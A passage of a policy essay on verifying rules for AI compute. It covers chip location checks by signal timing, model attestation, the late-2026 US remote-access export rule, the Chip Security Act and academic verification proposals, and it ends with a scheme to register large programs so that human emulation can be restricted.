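| What the verifier must know | Tenant | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | Yes, because the provider has the chips | Mostly, with location checks and inspections | Only with inspections, and not for hidden chips |
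| Who uses it | Mostly, though shell companies can hide the real customer | Partly, because the company keeps the customer records | Rarely, without intelligence work |
| How much it computes | Yes, from billing records | An upper limit from the number of chips, and a looser estimate from power | An upper limit, for known chips only |
| Which model it runs | Yes, if the tenant has to attest | For declared work | For declared work, on machines both sides trust |
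| What kind of work it does | Often, but less so under confidential computing | Sometimes, with the verifier's own instruments | Not yet |
| What the work is for | Only by reading the requests | Only from the company's own records | No |

Location is the easiest of these to check from a distance, because a verifier can time a signal. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away through optical fibre. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer they would have to extract the chip's key and use it in a computer near the landmark.

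CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It recommends timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. The study predicts that the signals will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. For example, some data centres have no internet connection, so a chip that doesn't answer may still be where it should be.

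The identity of the model may be the most useful thing to check under a rule on inference. A regulator could require companies to serve only models that have passed a safety test. It would study each model once, and afterwards would only need to confirm that the same model was being served. Attestation, re-execution and cryptographic proofs can all help with this. None of these methods would reveal a second model that the operator had not declared.

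This approach can also help with rules about what a model may be used for. A regulator could require an approved filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and check the filter's hash along with the model's. The regulator would then have good evidence that the filter was loaded, but the filter could still miss a carefully worded request.

Even an accurate workload classifier is less useful here, because permitted and forbidden requests are both inference. It helps when a rule treats inference differently from something else, such as training or emulation.

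### American export rules in late 2026

American law has so far concentrated on the first three rows of the table. For many years, export controls covered the shipping of a chip but not its use from abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing through the cloud fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that an exporter would have needed a licence to ship to China.

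On 19 November 2026, a new rule narrowed that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

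The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The rule adds up computing across data centres that are networked to share work, which makes the simplest form of compute structuring harder. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

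This test does not depend on what the chips compute. Suppose 12,500 H100s in a third country were running a human emulation for a company in Shanghai. Their combined score would be 200 million, almost 17 times the threshold, so the supplier would need a licence, as it would if the chips were forecasting the weather. If the customer were French, this test would not require a licence for either job.

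The threshold also allows a great deal of inference. At a tenth of their peak speed, 750 H100s could handle about five million of the 6,000-token exchanges a day.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them. Transactions for qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule also formally removes an export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework that included this classification.

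Some export conditions concern the purpose for which chips are used. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for selling Nvidia's H200. The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military or weapons uses, describe how the buyer checks its customers, and list intended remote users in certain countries. Another condition limits the chips' total processing performance to half of what American customers have received. BIS learns about purpose from the exporter's paperwork, not from measuring what the chips do.

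### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would require a way of detecting whether exported chips have been smuggled to forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

An earlier amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025, would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The later committee version gives the Commerce Department more choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic inspections. The department would have up to a year after enactment to require one.

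Rehman, who is not a lawyer, thinks this is too weak. Regularly scheduled inspections would give an operator time to move incriminating chips, so she wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. She also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes, because the department has two years to study them and two more to require them. Another section would let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

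In early December 2026, the act had a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it as one of three chip bills lawmakers were considering adding. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills, presumably the same three, and that the full text could appear within days. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Like the Chip Security Act, it concerns who receives a chip and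 where.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the Chip Security Act. In a March statement, SIA (2026) called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also warned that rushed requirements could damage trust in American chips and make them harder to export.

Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says the company was much more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, notes that Nvidia had already called software-based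 location checks "technically feasible to develop".

Within three weeks of Foster's interview, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person.

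Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when the chip's owner cooperates, but it does not show that tracking would work against an owner willing to tamper with the hardware. The second case is closer to what the association means by "untested". Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance, so it may already collect readings that a workload classifier could use. But Nvidia's new requirement covers only what the chips are and where they are.

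### Proposals that go beyond location

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure their systems, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. This makes good use of information providers already have, and a few large companies could cover much of the market.

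Reporting by cloud providers suits training better than inference, because a company that trains a model usually rents the chips itself. A company that serves a chatbot has millions of users, and the cloud provider never deals with them. The provider could verify that the company exists and measure how much computing it buys, but would depend on the company to notice that one user was planning an attack. Google and some other providers also develop AI, so they would be reporting partly on themselves.

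Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways for governments to verify one another's compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. One rule they consider is that states should widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating the risks. Compliance with this inference rule depends mainly on which model is running. Workload certificates could identify the declared models, power sensors could be used to check for undeclared work, and employees could report anything these methods missed.

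The benefit of several layers depends on how independently they fail. If each of six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would have about a 98% chance of catching it (1 − 0.5^6). But an undeclared building with loyal staff could defeat most of the layers at once. Baker and colleagues also say that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

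Scher and Thiergart consider agreements that would let countries keep running AI models while restricting the training of new ones. Such an agreement would cost the economy much less than a ban on both, so governments might be more willing to sign it. A verifier could support it without reading anyone's conversations. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips would carry a chatbot's text but make large training runs very slow.

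The line between training and inference is less clear than this suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and weight updates make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more computing than the updates do. One data centre could therefore produce attempts under an inference-only rule and send them as text to a smaller site that updated the weights. Light fine-tuning is also a problem because it can fit within one group of chips. Rahman and Tajdari found it the hardest disguise to detect, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. These weaknesses matter less if the agreement is only meant to stop the largest training runs.

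### Surveillance, secrets and remote control

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can do much of the monitoring with records such as chip-hours and customer identities, without looking at code or conversations. For a rule on training, this is a good answer to the common objection that monitoring chips means monitoring the people who use them. It is less convincing for a rule about harmful requests, because a person or program has to read the text.

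An automatic filter would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of five million conversations a day, a person would have to read 5,000 innocent conversations daily, or the operator would have to block them unread. A regulator could avoid receiving the text by checking only that the filter was running, but it would then have to rely on the operator to handle the flagged conversations properly.

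Companies and governments also worry that secrets, such as a model's weights, could leak. To address this, Baker et al. and Cankaya et al. propose designs that keep private data inside a secure facility. If the two sides couldn't agree on a facility, zero-knowledge proofs could protect the weights instead.

These protections do not help with a register of chip locations. Even if it contained no data from the chips, the register could show a rival where a country's largest data centres were and who used them. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers for location checks. A foreign government might still be unwilling to trust an organisation that the American government had certified.

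Another fear is that a tracking system could be used to switch chips off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly designed rules could make foreign buyers lose trust in American chips. But it reports that the draft Chip Security Act does not call for kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft postpones telemetry and deliberate slowing of chips until after a feasibility study. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks need no kill switches, backdoors or hardware changes.

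That reply is adequate for the act because the act requires so little. To enforce a rule about workloads, a regulator would want telemetry and a way to slow chips, among other tools, as in Baker and colleagues' expiring licences. A foreign hospital that depended on a chip with such a licence would have good reason to ask what would happen if relations between the two governments broke down. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to propose something closer to this in 2027. Under the proposal, operating advanced GPUs would require a licence, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect.

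New mechanisms can also introduce security flaws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a software update could add location checks to the attestation GPUs already have, without adding hardware vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for hardware, but a flaw in the update could still affect every chip that installed it, and attacks on the existing attestation have succeeded before. CSIS notes that the draft act would make the commerce secretary responsible for ensuring that required mechanisms do not create exploitable weaknesses.

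### Exempting inference but restricting emulation

A government that wanted to limit emulations without restricting ordinary AI might require a permit to run an emulation and exempt AI inference, which would be the simplest wording. Enforcing this would depend on recognising which kind of work a chip was doing. That is among the hardest things in the table to verify, especially if an operator had converted the emulation into a learned model. The exemption would also give operators a reason to make that conversion, since anything that passed for a chatbot would need no permit.

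Without a register of approved programs, the regulator would have to prove that a suspicious program was an emulation when the operator insisted it was a language model. Requiring registration would put the burden of proof on the operator. For example, the law could allow jobs on more than 1,000 accelerators only if the program and its main data files were registered. Before running a new program, the operator would have to explain what it did and supply enough code and documentation to support that explanation. If the regulator could not tell whether the program was an emulation, it could refuse registration. The verifier would then only have to check whether a chip was running a registered program, because running an unregistered one would break the rule whatever it was.

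The drawback is that AI inference would lose its exemption. A company that changed its chatbot software every week would need 52 approvals a year, unless the regulator accepted minor changes automatically. In that case, an operator could try to pass off a major change as a minor one. Researchers who edit their code many times a day would need their own supervised category. The threshold would exempt most small laboratories, but the regulator would have to lower it if emulations came to need fewer chips. A general brain simulator would need separate approval for each large wiring file.

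The objections about surveillance and remote control would also be stronger, because the register would cover every large program instead of a few suspicious ones. A government could use the register to delay a competitor or block research it disliked. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

Registration would still need to be combined with the other methods. A registered chatbot could run beside an unregistered emulation, so the verifier would have to account for spare capacity. An approved emulation could also run more often than its permit allowed, so the register would have to record how many copies there were and how much hardware each used.

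The scheme would be easiest to enforce against a cloud tenant, because the provider could refuse to start a large job without an attested hash from the register. Enforcing it against a company with its own chips would require hardware that resists tampering by its owner, or regular inspections with repeated samples of the company's work. Two rival states would have to agree on the register's contents and allow inspections of each other's data centres, and they would still have to search for undeclared chips.
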